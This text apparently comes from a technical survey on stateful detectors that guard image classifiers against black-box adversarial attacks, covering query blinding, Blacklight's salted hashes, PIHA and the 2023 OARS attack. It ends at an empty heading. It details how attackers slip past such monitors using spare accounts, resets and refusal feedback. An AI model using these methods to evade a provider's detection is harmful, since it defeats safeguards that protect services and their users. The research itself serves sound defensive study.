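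Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, state that with k neighbours, detections divided by queries can't exceed 1/(k + 1). They tested the detector against attackers who make an image classifier do a different job, such as sorting medical scans, by surrounding each picture with a frame. The detector reached 83% to 97% of the maximum rate when the attacker built the frame entirely through queries. When the attacker first built the frame on a substitute model, the detector reached 68% to 89% of the maximum, and the attacker needed far fewer queries. They didn't test an attacker who was trying to avoid the detector.

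The limit matters even more if the provider doesn't ban accounts. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) tested five attacks against the detector on CIFAR-10, and the detector flagged only 1.0% to 1.8% of their queries. It can flag at most 1 query in 51, or just under 2%. When the service only rejected the flagged queries, attackers who kept going succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

### Query blinding

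Chen and colleagues also designed attacks against their own detector, using a method they named query blinding. The attacker wants the model's answer for an image x without sending x or anything recognisably close to it. A blinding function turns x into one or more altered images, which the attacker sends instead. A revealing function then estimates the answer for x from the model's answers to the altered images.

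In the simplest version, the attacker sends one altered copy of the image x and uses the label the classifier returns as the label of x. Randomly changing the brightness of two nearly identical pictures of a dog makes them less alike, but a good classifier should still label both as dogs. Chen and colleagues tried eight such changes, including shifts, rotations, cropping, contrast adjustments and two kinds of noise.

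If the service returns scores, two altered images can reveal more. The attacker picks a random direction and sends one image at a distance of 1 from x and another at a distance of 1.1. Suppose their scores for "dog" are 0.50 and 0.49. The score falls by 0.01 over the last 0.1 of distance, so the attacker adds 0.10 for the full distance back to x and estimates its score as 0.60. In general, with scores y₀ at distance d and y₁ at distance d + ε, where ε is now the small gap between the two images, the estimate is

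f(x) ≈ y₀ + (d / ε) × (y₀ − y₁)

The method works to the extent that the model is roughly linear near x, and averaging over several directions improves it. Chen and colleagues found that score-based NES could beat their detector this way, and they claim protection only for services that return labels alone.

Their strongest blinding function for label-only services was an auto-encoder, a neural network that redraws an image. They trained it to preserve the label a classifier gave the image while making two redrawings of the same image differ as much as possible, up to a pixel distance of 10. To avoid giving the attacker inside knowledge of the target, they used a separate classifier trained on a tenth of the data. The attacker could also discard any altered image that was too similar to one already sent.

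### Results of the adaptive attacks

The table shows the main results. The last column gives detections, where Chen and colleagues reported them, for a simpler version of the detector that compared pixels instead of encodings. All figures except the success rates are averages over successful attempts.

| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Detections | Detections, comparing pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
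| NES, small brightness changes | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | 263 |
| NES, large brightness changes | 43% | 24,500 | 481 | 60 |
| NES, auto-encoder | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 12 |
| Boundary Attack, auto-encoder | 61% | 34,200 | 240 | not reported |
| Attack through a local substitute model, untargeted | 14% | 8,192 | 82 | not reported |

Small brightness changes did not hide the NES queries. Detections fell from 6,377 to 264 because the attacker used 2 labels instead of 50 to estimate each score and sent far fewer queries, but the detector still fired at its maximum rate. Even comparing pixels was enough to catch these queries, because the brightness changes moved an image by about 2.3 on average, below the pixel threshold of about 5.1.

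The encoder helped when the brightness changes were larger. These changes moved an image just past the pixel threshold, so the version that compared pixels fired only 60 times, while the full detector fired 481 times. But this was a fairly easy test, because Chen and colleagues had trained the encoder on the same kinds of changes that the attacker used. The auto-encoder produced changes that the encoder hadn't seen in training, and against these the detector fired at only about 37% of its maximum rate.

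Blinding worked less well with the Boundary Attack, which uses the labels it receives to decide how far to step. Random brightness changes misled it about where the boundary was, so it shortened its steps too much and got stuck. Its success rate fell from 100% to 2%. For the attack in the last row, the attacker queried widely spaced points around the image, trained a small substitute model on their labels and used it for a transfer attack. This seldom worked, but it caused the fewest detections.

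Chen and colleagues concluded that an attacker could weaken the defense but not defeat it. Their best attack triggered 97 detections, so an attacker would have needed roughly that many accounts to produce one adversarial example, plus more for any failed attempts.

An attacker might do better by learning how the encoder works, but the provider keeps it secret, and a ban is the only clue. The 2019 paper estimates that each banned account reveals at most about 5.6 bits of information, roughly as much as six yes-or-no answers, and that an attacker would therefore need thousands of accounts. The provider can also delay bans to hide which query set off the detector. Later attackers didn't need to copy an encoder, because attackers can learn from refusals alone how far apart queries have to be to avoid detection, as a 2023 attack covered in a later section showed.

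### The cost of staying undetected

Chen and colleagues also estimated how much time or money an attacker would need to avoid detection with a single account, assuming the attacker knew when the next query would be flagged. If the provider deletes each query after 100 hours, the attacker can wait for all the stored queries to be deleted each of the 97 times a query would be flagged. That takes 9,700 hours, or more than a year. If the provider instead keeps the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push out the old ones by sending 10,000 random pictures each time. That takes about 970,000 queries, which would have cost about $1,500 at Google's 2019 price, compared with $20 for the same attack without the detector.

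These figures apply only to an attacker who uses one account. An attacker with many accounts can avoid detection without waiting or sending filler, by sending 50 queries from each account and then switching to the next. The Boundary Attack's 14,720 queries would take 295 accounts and cause no detections. The defense therefore depends on how hard it is to get accounts, which is covered in the later section on prices and bans.

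### Adding a defense against transfer attacks

Query monitoring can't catch a transfer attack, so Chen and colleagues combined their detector with ensemble adversarial training. The provider trains the model on adversarial examples built against it and several other models, which makes it harder to fool with examples built against yet another model.

The test used adversarial examples built on a substitute model trained on the same data as the target, then sent to the target. With a simple one-step gradient attack, 73.8% of untargeted examples fooled an ordinary model, but only 14.4% fooled the specially trained one. For a stronger attack, the figure fell from 59.1% to 16.4%, and for its targeted version from 18.8% to 1.0%. However, the model's error rate on unaltered images rose from 7.8% to 14.6%, so honest customers would get almost twice as many wrong answers.

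The detector still worked on the retrained model. The best Boundary Attack succeeded 95% of the time but triggered an average of 391 detections, and the best NES attack succeeded only 17% of the time and averaged 442. Chen and colleagues suggested that the combination might be the first unified defense against black-box attacks, but it offers no protection if someone steals the model. It also doesn't protect against an attacker who will settle for any misclassified picture, since a classifier that is right 92% of the time misclassifies about one in 13 ordinary images.

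### Two to 21 accounts in 2023

In 2023, Feng and colleagues got past the detector with ordinary attacks and no blinding. They first tested what kind of defense the service had. In the test, the attacker opens an account and keeps sending the same picture until the service reacts, which takes about 50 queries with this detector. The attacker then opens a second account and sends the picture again. If the service flags it immediately, the accounts share one store. If not, each account probably has its own, and the attacker can change accounts after every ban.

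The table compares the 2023 results with those from 2019. Both groups used CIFAR-10, and the 2023 figures include the queries used for the test. QEBA is a variant of HopSkipJump that draws its random nudges from a smaller set of patterns, and SurFree is a label-only attack that tries random directions without estimating a gradient. For 2019, the last column gives the number of detections, each of which would have caused an account to be closed.

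| Attack | Year | Output used | Goal | Distance | Queries | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 2019 | labels | targeted | ℓ∞ | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary Attack | 2019 | labels | targeted | ℓ∞ | 14,720 | 288 |
| NES | 2023 | scores | targeted | ℓ∞ | 861 | 18 |
| HopSkipJump | 2023 | labels | targeted | ℓ2 | 1,063 | 21 |
| QEBA | 2023 | labels | targeted | ℓ2 | 948 | 19 |
| Boundary Attack | 2023 | labels | untargeted | ℓ2 | 680 | 14 |
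| SurFree | 2023 | labels | untargeted | ℓ2 | 146 | 3 |
| Square Attack | 2023 | scores | untargeted | ℓ∞ | 67 | 2 |

The Square Attack succeeded on 98% of images, and the other attacks succeeded on all of them. These attacks needed fewer queries than those in 2019, but the number of accounts was still roughly the number of queries divided by 51, so the encoder was no worse at recognising attacks.

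Part of the reduction comes from easier conditions. NES and the Square Attack had access to scores, whereas Chen and colleagues designed their detector for services that return only labels, which they considered the most realistic case. Three of the 2023 attacks were untargeted. The budget was nominally 0.05 in both years, but four of the 2023 attacks measured it as an ℓ2 distance adjusted for image size, which lets some pixel values change by more than 0.05 if others change by less.

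Li and colleagues had run some of the same attacks on CIFAR-10, which helps separate these effects. Their targeted Boundary Attack with an ℓ2 budget needed a median of 2,076 queries, compared with an average of 14,720 with the ℓ∞ budget in 2019 and 680 for the untargeted version in 2023. The changes in distance measure and goal may therefore both have mattered, though the models and the types of average also differed. Their label-only NES attack needed a median of 6,447 queries, about a fiftieth of the 2019 average, with the same kind of target and the same budget. So the 2019 figure of 6,377 detections is probably due largely to how Chen and colleagues set up the attack.

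HopSkipJump and QEBA offer the fairest comparison with the 2019 tests because they also used only labels and had to reach a chosen class. They needed 21 and 19 accounts, respectively, while the best attack in those tests needed 97. The ℓ2 budget probably explains some of this gap, but HopSkipJump and QEBA are also more efficient than the Boundary Attack and label-only NES, which Chen and colleagues had started from.

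A provider could try to ban attackers sooner by comparing each query with fewer than 50 neighbours, but Feng and colleagues conclude from the original measurements that this would cause far more false alarms. An attacker could also still make some queries from each new account before the ban, because the detector never compares queries across accounts.

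## Blacklight: one shared record of image fingerprints

The 2019 detector keeps a separate store for each account, so an attacker benefits from controlling many accounts, known as Sybil accounts. Li and colleagues found that when an attacker opened a new account after every ban, neither that detector nor PRADA reduced the success of any of eight attacks on CIFAR-10.

Li and colleagues designed Blacklight to close this gap. They released it as a preprint in 2020 and presented an extended version at the USENIX Security conference in 2022. Blacklight keeps one record of all customers' queries since the last reset and compares each new query with it, so changing accounts doesn't help the attacker. If a query is too similar to a stored one, the service refuses to answer it but keeps the account open. Li and colleagues reasoned that a ban does a lot of harm to an honest customer after one false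 alarm but barely hinders an attacker with spare accounts. But refusal works only if the detector catches nearly every attack query, since the attacker gets another answer each time it misses one.

The 2019 detector would have been too slow if its stores had been merged into one. With a million stored queries, it took 12 seconds to check a new query, while the classifier took 0.05 seconds. Comparing one ImageNet picture with a million others pixel by pixel took 23 minutes. Li and colleagues wanted a defense that could work for a company like Facebook, which they say processes about 300 million images a day.

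### From pixels to a fingerprint

Blacklight reduces each image to a short list of numbers, its fingerprint, in three steps, and then compares fingerprints:

1. Round the pixel values. Blacklight adds a secret random number, a salt, to each value on the scale of 0 to 255, wraps the sum around if it passes the top of the scale, divides by 50 and drops the remainder. This gives each value a code from 0 to 5, and a small change usually leaves the code the same. Each value has its own salt, so the attacker doesn't know which values are close to a change of code. The model still receives the original image.
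2. Hash overlapping windows. Blacklight writes the codes in one long row and reads them through a window 20 codes wide, moving it one place at a time. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 windows. A cryptographic hash function turns each window, combined with another secret salt, into a number that looks random. Identical windows give identical hashes, but changing a single code gives an unrelated hash, and nobody can work backwards from a hash to its window.
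3. Keep the 50 highest hashes. Because the hashes look random, this amounts to a random sample of the windows. Two near-copies of an image get almost the same sample, and an attacker can't predict which windows will be in it.
4. Compare. If the new fingerprint shares more than 25 of its 50 hashes with any one stored fingerprint, the service refuses the query.

A row of 12 pixel values shows how this works. In this invented example, a window holds 3 codes, a fingerprint holds 4 hashes, and there is no salt in the rounding. The attacker sends one query and then a second in which every value has changed by 1 or 2:

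| Query | Pixel values | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 23, 118, 74, 165, 201, 88, 31, 172, 140, 226, 213, 67 | 0 2 1 3 4 1 0 3 2 4 4 1 |
| Second | 24, 116, 75, 167, 199, 87, 33, 171, 141, 224, 214, 65 | 0 2 1 3 3 1 0 3 2 4 4 1 |

Only the fifth code changes, because only the fifth value crosses a multiple of 50. Three of the ten windows contain it:

| Window | First query | Hash | Second query | Hash |
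|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 2 1 | 518 | 0 2 1 | 518 |
| 2 | 2 1 3 | 907 | 2 1 3 | 907 |
| 3 | 1 3 4 | 342 | 1 3 3 | 417 |
| 4 | 3 4 1 | 866 | 3 3 1 | 590 |
| 5 | 4 1 0 | 129 | 3 1 0 | 822 |
| 6 | 1 0 3 | 731 | 1 0 3 | 731 |
| 7 | 0 3 2 | 254 | 0 3 2 | 254 |
| 8 | 3 2 4 | 975 | 3 2 4 | 975 |
| 9 | 2 4 4 | 663 | 2 4 4 | 663 |
| 10 | 4 4 1 | 480 | 4 4 1 | 480 |

The first fingerprint is 975, 907, 866 and 731. The second is 975, 907, 822 and 731. They share three of four hashes, so Blacklight rejects the second query.

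For full-size images, Li and colleagues worked out how likely Blacklight is to flag a pair of images when D of their N windows differ. The probability is at most

Σ C(N − D, k) × C(D, 50 − k) / C(N, 50), summed over k from 26 to 50

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the chance of drawing more than 25 unchanged windows when drawing 50 at random. If 30% of a CIFAR-10 image's windows have changed, the formula gives more than 99%. If 70% have changed, it gives less than 0.1%. The rates that Li and colleagues measured were close to this limit.

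The comparison is fast because Blacklight indexes each stored image under all 50 of its hashes. It looks up the new query's hashes and counts how often each earlier image appears. Checking a CIFAR-10 image against a million fingerprints took 4 to 8 milliseconds, and the time hardly depended on how many fingerprints were stored. A GPU version took 0.4 milliseconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 20 for an ImageNet image. A million fingerprints take up about 2 gigabytes.

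### Detection and false alarms

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on MNIST handwritten digits, German traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each attack had up to 100,000 queries to get an image classified as a randomly chosen target class. The ImageNet results are typical. ECO is a score-based attack that searches over a limited set of changes instead of estimating gradients. Policy-Driven is a variant of HopSkipJump that uses a neural network to choose its direction.

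| Attack | Output used | Success without Blacklight | Share of queries flagged | Average queries to first flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | scores | 99% | 99.4% | 2 |
| ECO | scores | 93% | 99.6% | 2 |
| NES | labels | 20% | 98.2% | 2 |
| Boundary Attack | labels | 74% | 95.1% | 42 |
| HopSkipJump | labels | 99% | 98.7% | 7 |
| QEBA | labels | 100% | 98.3% | 6 |
| SurFree | labels | 100% | 97.6% | 7 |
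| Policy-Driven | labels | 100% | 99.1% | 8 |

When Blacklight refused the flagged queries, no attack succeeded on any of the four datasets. On the three smaller datasets, it flagged only about 64% of the Boundary Attack's queries, because that attack approaches the original image slowly and its early queries are further apart. The Boundary Attack still failed when Li and colleagues gave it a million queries. Some of the other failures are weak evidence for Blacklight, because label-only NES reached its target on only 1% of the digits even without a defense. Li and colleagues also built a version for text, which stopped three attacks on a film-review classifier.

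Blacklight wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of the images in each dataset's test set. When Li and colleagues sent a million ImageNet images without resetting the store, the rate was 0.37%. Some increase is expected because, as the shared store grows, each new image has more earlier ones to match. At 300 million images a day, a rate of 0.37% would mean about 1.1 million wrongful refusals a day.

Blacklight's false positive rate on pictures of similar things ranged from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail" in a test that used 80,000 photographs downloaded from Flickr for each of 20 search words. Exact duplicates, about 1,000 per search word, were removed before the test. Under Blacklight's rule, the second person to upload a widely shared picture would get no answer. A provider could probably avoid this by returning the earlier answer again, which would tell an attacker nothing new.

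### "Skilled" and "oracle" adversaries

The 2020 preprint distinguishes two kinds of adaptive attacker. A "skilled" adversary knows that Blacklight protects the model but doesn't know its settings. An "oracle" adversary knows everything except the secret salts.

The skilled adversary tried to make queries less similar by adding noise, shifting, rotating or enlarging the images, or taking bigger steps. These changes often made the attack itself fail. On CIFAR-10, noise with a standard deviation of 0.0005 (on a scale of 0 to 1) cut HopSkipJump's success rate to 20% even without Blacklight. NES still succeeded in every run with small shifts, but Blacklight detected every attack that would otherwise have succeeded.

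However, "detected" here means that Blacklight flagged at least one query before the attack finished. That would matter a great deal if the provider banned accounts, but Blacklight only refuses to answer the flagged query, so the attacker can continue. For these tests, Li and colleagues didn't report how many queries Blacklight flagged or how often the attacks succeeded despite refusals, so the 100% detection rates are weaker evidence than they look. The same goes for their simulation of more efficient future attacks, in which they kept only 50 queries from each recorded attack and Blacklight still detected 89% to 100% of them.

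The oracle adversary can calculate which pixels to change so that a query's hashes don't match earlier ones. In the preprint, the changes needed to avoid every earlier hash exceeded the perturbation budget after 23 queries. If the attacker allowed up to 25 matches, just within Blacklight's limit, the budget lasted 533 queries. HopSkipJump needed a median of 957 queries on the same model, so 533 was too few in 2020, but attacks have become more efficient since.

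In the 2022 version, Li and colleagues measured how often such attacks succeeded with and without the salt in the rounding. Without it, an attacker could work out the rounding step and the window width by sending pairs of similar queries and seeing which ones the service refused. HopSkipJump then succeeded on 25% of CIFAR-10 images. With the salt, no attack succeeded, even when the attacker knew the rounding step, the window width and how far the window moved each time. This attacker's queries escaped detection, but the changes to the images were so large that the answers no longer showed where the decision boundary was. As a rough estimate of their size, changing one pixel value in 20 by 50 intensity levels alters every window of a CIFAR-10 image and gives a root-mean-square change of 0.044, nearly the whole budget of 0.05.

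Later attackers did better. Lee and colleagues combined the Boundary Attack with much the same trick, changing one random value per window by 50 steps up or down. They report that this got past Blacklight running with its salts and recommended settings, but they show one example and give no success rate. Feng and colleagues defeated Blacklight more thoroughly in 2023 by learning from its refusals, as the next section explains.

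### Waiting for the daily reset

A provider has to empty the store periodically to save space, so an oracle adversary can stop at each refusal and continue after the next reset. HopSkipJump needed 1,121 queries and 1,092 resets on average to succeed this way on CIFAR-10, so it got about one useful answer per reset. With daily resets, the attack would take three years, and label-only NES would take 180.

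The three-year estimate depends on how many queries the attack needs. DPAttack needs a median of 39 queries for an untargeted attack, which would take less than six weeks at one query a day. The comparison is rough because the HopSkipJump attack targeted a particular class on a different model, but it shows that slowing attackers down becomes less useful as attacks need fewer queries.

### PIHA and perceptual hashes

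Blacklight's hashes change completely when a single code changes, whereas a perceptual hash is meant to change little or not at all as long as the picture looks the same. In *PIHA*, Choi, Shin and Choi (2023) built a detector on perceptual hashing.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) describes how PIHA works. PIHA blurs the image slightly and keeps only each pixel's hue, discarding brightness and colour strength. It totals the hues in each 7-by-7-pixel block and records whether that total is higher or lower than those of neighbouring blocks. Slight noise mostly averages out within a block, and changes that affect the whole picture tend to leave these comparisons unchanged. *Robust Defense Techniques against Adversarial Examples for Image-based Deep Learning Models* (Choi, 2022) reports that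 PIHA detected more attack queries than either Blacklight or the 2019 detector.

A perceptual hash may also wrongly match different pictures of the same scene. Li and colleagues had tried an older perceptual hash, dhash, which wrongly flagged over 10% of the Flickr photographs and 67% of a set of video frames. They didn't test PIHA.

### Why fewer false alarms mean fewer detections

Any such detector needs a threshold for how similar two queries can be before it flags them. A looser threshold catches more attack queries but also flags more legitimate ones. Hooda and colleagues tried to prove how closely the detection and false positive rates are linked. They use β for the standard deviation of the random noise that an attacker adds to an image to estimate a gradient.

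They start with a simplified detector that rounds each pixel value to the nearest whole number and flags a query only if it rounds to exactly the same result as an earlier one. They assume that honest images are well spread out, each scattered around its own whole-number point. For an image with a single pixel, they prove that

detection rate ≤ 1 − 2 × (1 − Φ(0.5/β)) × (1 − false positive rate)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With a false positive rate of 1%, the detector can catch at most 95% of queries when β is 0.25, and at most 69% when β is 0.5. For an image with d pixels, the published formula raises 2 × (1 − Φ(0.5/β)) to the power d, which gives the chance that every pixel rounds differently. But one such pixel is enough to escape this detector. The published limit is therefore correct but far too generous for large images.

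Their general theorem covers any feature extractor, the part of a detector that turns an image into the numbers it compares, as long as it is smooth in a particular sense. There must be two positive constants, K_L and K_U, such that the distance between two images' features is always at least K_L times and at most K_U times the distance between the images. The detector flags a query if its features lie within a fixed threshold of an earlier query's. Let M be the average distance between two honest images. The detection rate is then at most the probability that the attacker's noise is shorter than

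R = (K_U / K_L) × M / (1 − false positive rate)

This is because the threshold must be small enough compared with M to keep the false positive rate on honest pairs low. That limits how far the attacker can move an image and still be caught. More widely spread queries (a larger β) therefore lower the upper bound on detection, while more varied honest images or a larger ratio K_U / K_L raise it.

This ceiling is very high in practice. Noise with β = 0.01 moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.55. Unrelated images are much further apart, since the 2019 detector's pixel threshold of 5.1 flagged only 0.1% of honest images. R must therefore be above 5.1, so the theorem allows almost perfect detection until β reaches roughly 0.09. The theorem identifies the relevant quantities, but the experiments are better evidence of how much each one matters.

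Hooda and colleagues used a million images from ImageNet and a million from TinyImages, the collection of 32 by 32 pixel images that CIFAR-10 comes from. They varied the thresholds of Blacklight and PIHA and measured detection on 100 images with added noise. In every setting, catching more attack queries meant more false alarms, and a larger β made the trade-off worse. PIHA could detect more than Blacklight on TinyImages, but both did badly on ImageNet once β was above 0.01.

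One test of the effect of smoothness compared how much the two extractors stretched or shrank the distances between 10,000 pairs of near-copies. The ratios varied more for PIHA, which suggests a larger K_U / K_L, and PIHA also detected more, as the theorem would predict. But neither extractor meets the theorem's assumptions, because their codes jump from one value to another, and the comparison covers only two detectors.

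Spreading queries out also makes the attack less effective. When Hooda and colleagues followed gradients estimated with a larger β, the model's error rose less. An attacker therefore needs a β large enough to escape the detector but small enough to give useful gradient estimates, and the theorem doesn't show whether such a value exists for a given defense.

### Camera stills

When a customer uploads stills from a fixed camera, the average distance between honest images is small. Li and colleagues tested a similar case with about 554,000 frames from YouTube videos of celebrities, again after removing exact duplicates. Blacklight wrongly flagged 1.74% of the frames, a rate the researchers considered very low.

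Lee and colleagues got a much worse result in 2026. They sent Blacklight 100 sequences of 50 camera stills each. It flagged all 100 with its CIFAR-10 settings and 96 with its ImageNet settings. Part of the difference comes from counting sequences instead of single images. If one flagged image is enough to flag a sequence, Blacklight would flag about 58 of 100 sequences at an error rate of 1.74% per image. The rest may come from the images themselves, since a fixed camera records the same background in every frame, while the celebrity videos vary more.

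Lee and colleagues then tuned Blacklight for overall accuracy, mainly by rounding pixel values less coarsely. It no longer flagged any of the camera sequences. But of 100 sequences from real attacks, all of which it had caught before, it caught only 53 on CIFAR-10 and 41 on ImageNet.

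## The 2023 attack that learned from rejected queries

Blacklight's secret salts hide which parts of an image it compares, but anyone who sends a query can see whether the service refuses it. The service refuses a query when the detector finds the image too similar to an earlier one, which is known as a collision. By sending copies of an image altered by different amounts, an attacker can find out how far apart queries must be to avoid collisions, without knowing anything about the hashes.

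### Retuning an old attack

Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Stateful Defenses Against Black-Box Adversarial Examples*, the first version of their paper, showed that changing one setting of NES was enough to get past Blacklight. Li and colleagues had tested NES with σ = 0.001, where σ is the size of the random nudges. Feng and colleagues also tried larger nudges, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and about 13,000 queries per image. Without an attack, the classifiers behind Blacklight labelled 91.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 78.3% of ImageNet images correctly. The table gives their accuracy under attack, and the share of queries that Blacklight refused during successful attacks:

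| σ | CIFAR-10: matching hashes | Refused | Accuracy | ImageNet: matching hashes | Refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 46 | 95.6% | 82.2% | 41 | 95.6% | 73.0% |
| 0.005 | 33 | 89.4% | 70.4% | 18 | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| 0.01 | 22 | 2.4% | 6.4% | 6 | 0.8% | 28.0% |
| 0.05 | under 1 | 0.6% | 6.8% | 0 | 0.9% | 50.0% |

The numbers of matching hashes are rough estimates calculated from Blacklight's recommended settings. With σ = 0.01, a pixel value moves by about 2 steps on the scale of 0 to 255, which changes its code about 4.1% of the time. A window on CIFAR-10 holds 20 codes, so about 44% of the windows (0.959²⁰) stay the same, and the two fingerprints share about 22 of their 50 hashes. Blacklight refuses a query only if they share more than 25. On ImageNet, the recommended window holds 50 codes, so even smaller pixel changes alter most windows. The estimates correctly predict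 whether Blacklight refuses most of the queries in all eight cases.

Larger nudges also make the attack less effective. On ImageNet, Blacklight rejected almost no queries at σ = 0.05, but the attack did much worse than at σ = 0.005. The attacker therefore wants the smallest nudges that get past the detector.

### Adapt: searching for the smallest safe spacing

The final version of the paper turned this into a general method, Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS). The "oracle" is the detector, which in effect returns a yes or no for each query. Rejection sampling is a standard statistical technique of drawing at random and discarding the draws that fail a test. OARS is added to existing attacks and has two parts, which Feng and colleagues call "adapt" and "resample".

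In the first part, the attacker runs a binary search for the right spacing, σ. For each value tried, the attacker sends a batch of randomly perturbed copies of the image and counts the refusals. If the detector refuses too many, the attacker tries a larger σ, and otherwise a smaller one.

Suppose the attacker searches between 0 and 0.08, sends 20 copies at each step and tolerates a collision rate of 5%. The rates here are invented:

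| Step | σ | Refused | Collision rate | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0 of 20 | 0% | smaller |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0 of 20 | 0% | smaller |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1 of 20 | 5% | smaller |
| 4 | 0.005 | 18 of 20 | 90% | larger |
| 5 | 0.0075 | 12 of 20 | 60% | larger |

After 100 queries, the attacker knows that 0.01 is safe and 0.0075 is not, and uses 0.01. Feng and colleagues mostly allowed ten steps of 20 queries each, so a full search took up to 200 queries. For NES, they tolerated no collisions on CIFAR-10 and a collision rate of 5% on ImageNet.

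The attacker doesn't need to know which detector the service uses. Feng and colleagues kept the same search settings against every detector and changed them only between datasets. Choosing those settings took about 1,000 queries per dataset and less than 15 minutes. The researchers based the search ranges on what worked against undefended models, so a real attacker would need to practise on a similar model or send some extra queries to the service.

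### Resample: replacing refused queries

Even at a safe spacing, the detector occasionally rejects a query, and the attacker gets no score or label for it. In the second part of OARS, the attacker then draws a new random nudge of the same size and sends that instead, up to a fixed number of tries. The limit was 5 tries for NES and 20 for HopSkipJump on images.

Resampling alone would take too many queries. If the detector refuses a share c of the draws, the attacker needs 1/(1 − c) draws on average for each answer. Getting 64 answers takes about 67 queries at a collision rate of 5%, but about 1,450 at 95.6%, the rate for NES with its original setting. NES makes one gradient estimate per step, so the attacker would need that many queries at every step. Adapting first keeps the collision rate low, so resampling adds few queries.

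### Step sizes and boundary searches

The attacker also has to get the result of each step past the detector. If an NES step is too small, the detector refuses the new image as a near-copy of the last one. In the first version of the paper, the attacker doubled the step size after several refusals in a row and halved it when the refusals stopped. In the final version, the attacker runs a separate search for the step size, with its own tolerance for collisions. For NES on ImageNet, the attacker searched between 0.00005 and 0.1 and accepted a collision rate of 13%.

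Other attacks need different changes. The ordinary Square Attack alters only one square per query. *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, by Ali, Azad and colleagues, describes the OARS version as drawing several squares and preferring the combinations that cause the fewest detections. For the Boundary Attack, in the first version of the OARS paper, the attacker enlarged the random sideways steps when the detector refused too many of them. If the detector refused the following step towards the original image, the attacker skipped it and continued from the best sideways step.

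HopSkipJump's binary search for the decision boundary is a harder case, because its queries get closer together by design. Suppose the misclassified image and the original are 16 units apart and the detector refuses anything within 1 unit of an earlier query. The first midpoint is 8 units from either end, and the next three are 4, 2 and 1 units from their nearest neighbours, so the detector refuses the last one. An attacker who stops there has three answers instead of ten and knows the boundary only to within 2 units. That may still be enough for the next stage, because the nudges for estimating a direction are now larger too, and some will land on each side of the boundary.

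### Results on images and malware

Feng and colleagues tested OARS versions of six attacks on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and on a malware dataset. They used 100 samples per setting and allowed up to 100,000 queries for each. These are the success rates on images:

| Attack | CIFAR-10: Blacklight | CIFAR-10: PIHA | ImageNet: Blacklight | ImageNet: PIHA | CelebA-HQ: Blacklight | CelebA-HQ: PIHA |
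|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% | 83% | 100% | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| Square Attack | 93% | 99% | 84% | 87% | 96% | 100% |
| HopSkipJump | 82% | 76% | 50% | 91% | 77% | 90% |
| QEBA | 98% | 95% | 50% | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| SurFree | 81% | 67% | 93% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Boundary Attack | 98% | 90% | 38% | 46% | 73% | 70% |

Standard NES had never succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. With OARS, NES needed about 1,540 queries on CIFAR-10 and about 10,550 on ImageNet. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes one NES attack on an ImageNet picture in which 97.4% of 3,075 queries got past Blacklight, so only about 80 were rejected.

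Query blinding, the 2019 method of disguising each query, was much less effective. *Query Provenance Analysis* describes a version in which the attacker randomly rotates, shifts and rescales each image. Against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, its success rate was 5% with SurFree and 0% with the other five attacks. On ImageNet, its highest success rate was 27%, with the Boundary Attack. The attacker chooses the changes without feedback from the detector, so they may be too small to hide a query or so large that the answer is useless. On CelebA-HQ, however, the Boundary Attack succeeded against Blacklight 96% of the time with query blinding, compared with 73% with OARS.

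OARS was weakest on ImageNet, where its version of the Boundary Attack succeeded against Blacklight on only 38% of images and its versions of HopSkipJump and QEBA on 50%. Blacklight may not be the only reason for these low rates, since *Query Provenance Analysis* reports that standard QEBA succeeded on only 53% of ImageNet images with no defense. However, the OARS version of QEBA reached 96% against PIHA on the same dataset, so Blacklight was probably part of the reason.

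On the malware dataset, Feng and colleagues attacked IIoT-SDA, a stateful detector that Esmaeili and colleagues designed in 2022 for internet-connected industrial devices. They report that OARS significantly raised success rates against this detector, as it did against Blacklight, PIHA and the 2019 detector, which ordinary attacks could already beat with a few accounts. The search had to cover a much wider range than on images. For HopSkipJump, it ran from 0.001 to 20, compared with 1 to 2 on CIFAR-10.

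Feng and colleagues also tried the idea on text. TextFooler, an existing attack, removes one word at a time to see which words matter to the classifier, then replaces those with synonyms. It succeeded on all 100 texts without a defense and on none against Blacklight. Feng and colleagues then added and removed words and spaces until each query was far enough from the original, and succeeded 78% of the time. But this changed 20% of the words on average, which a reader would probably notice.

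### Repeat tests

*AdvQDet* (2024) reports a separate run of the same six attacks with similar results. Against Blacklight, they succeeded on 92% to 100% of CIFAR-10 images and 37% to 93% of ImageNet images. The Boundary Attack was again the weakest on ImageNet, at 37%, but HopSkipJump reached 93%, compared with 50% in the earlier run. *Query Provenance Analysis* gives the same figures for Blacklight and PIHA as Feng and colleagues on the three image datasets above, so those figures don't count as another confirmation. Its results on MNIST digits are new. Five of the attacks beat Blacklight 55% to 87% of the time, while NES did so 2% of the time.

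In June 2026, Lee and colleagues got much weaker results than Feng and colleagues, using 20 images per dataset and up to 50,000 queries. The OARS versions of HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack never succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet they succeeded 35% and 55% of the time. Chance can't explain the gap on CIFAR-10, because an attack with a true success rate of even 20% would fail on all 20 images only about 1% of the time. The implementations probably differed. Lee and colleagues' attacks needed 20,000 to 35,000 queries even without a defense, so the 50,000-query limit left little room for extra queries. Feng and colleagues' versions of the same two attacks beat Blacklight on CIFAR-10 with fewer than 3,000 queries on average.

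### Refusing at fewer matching hashes

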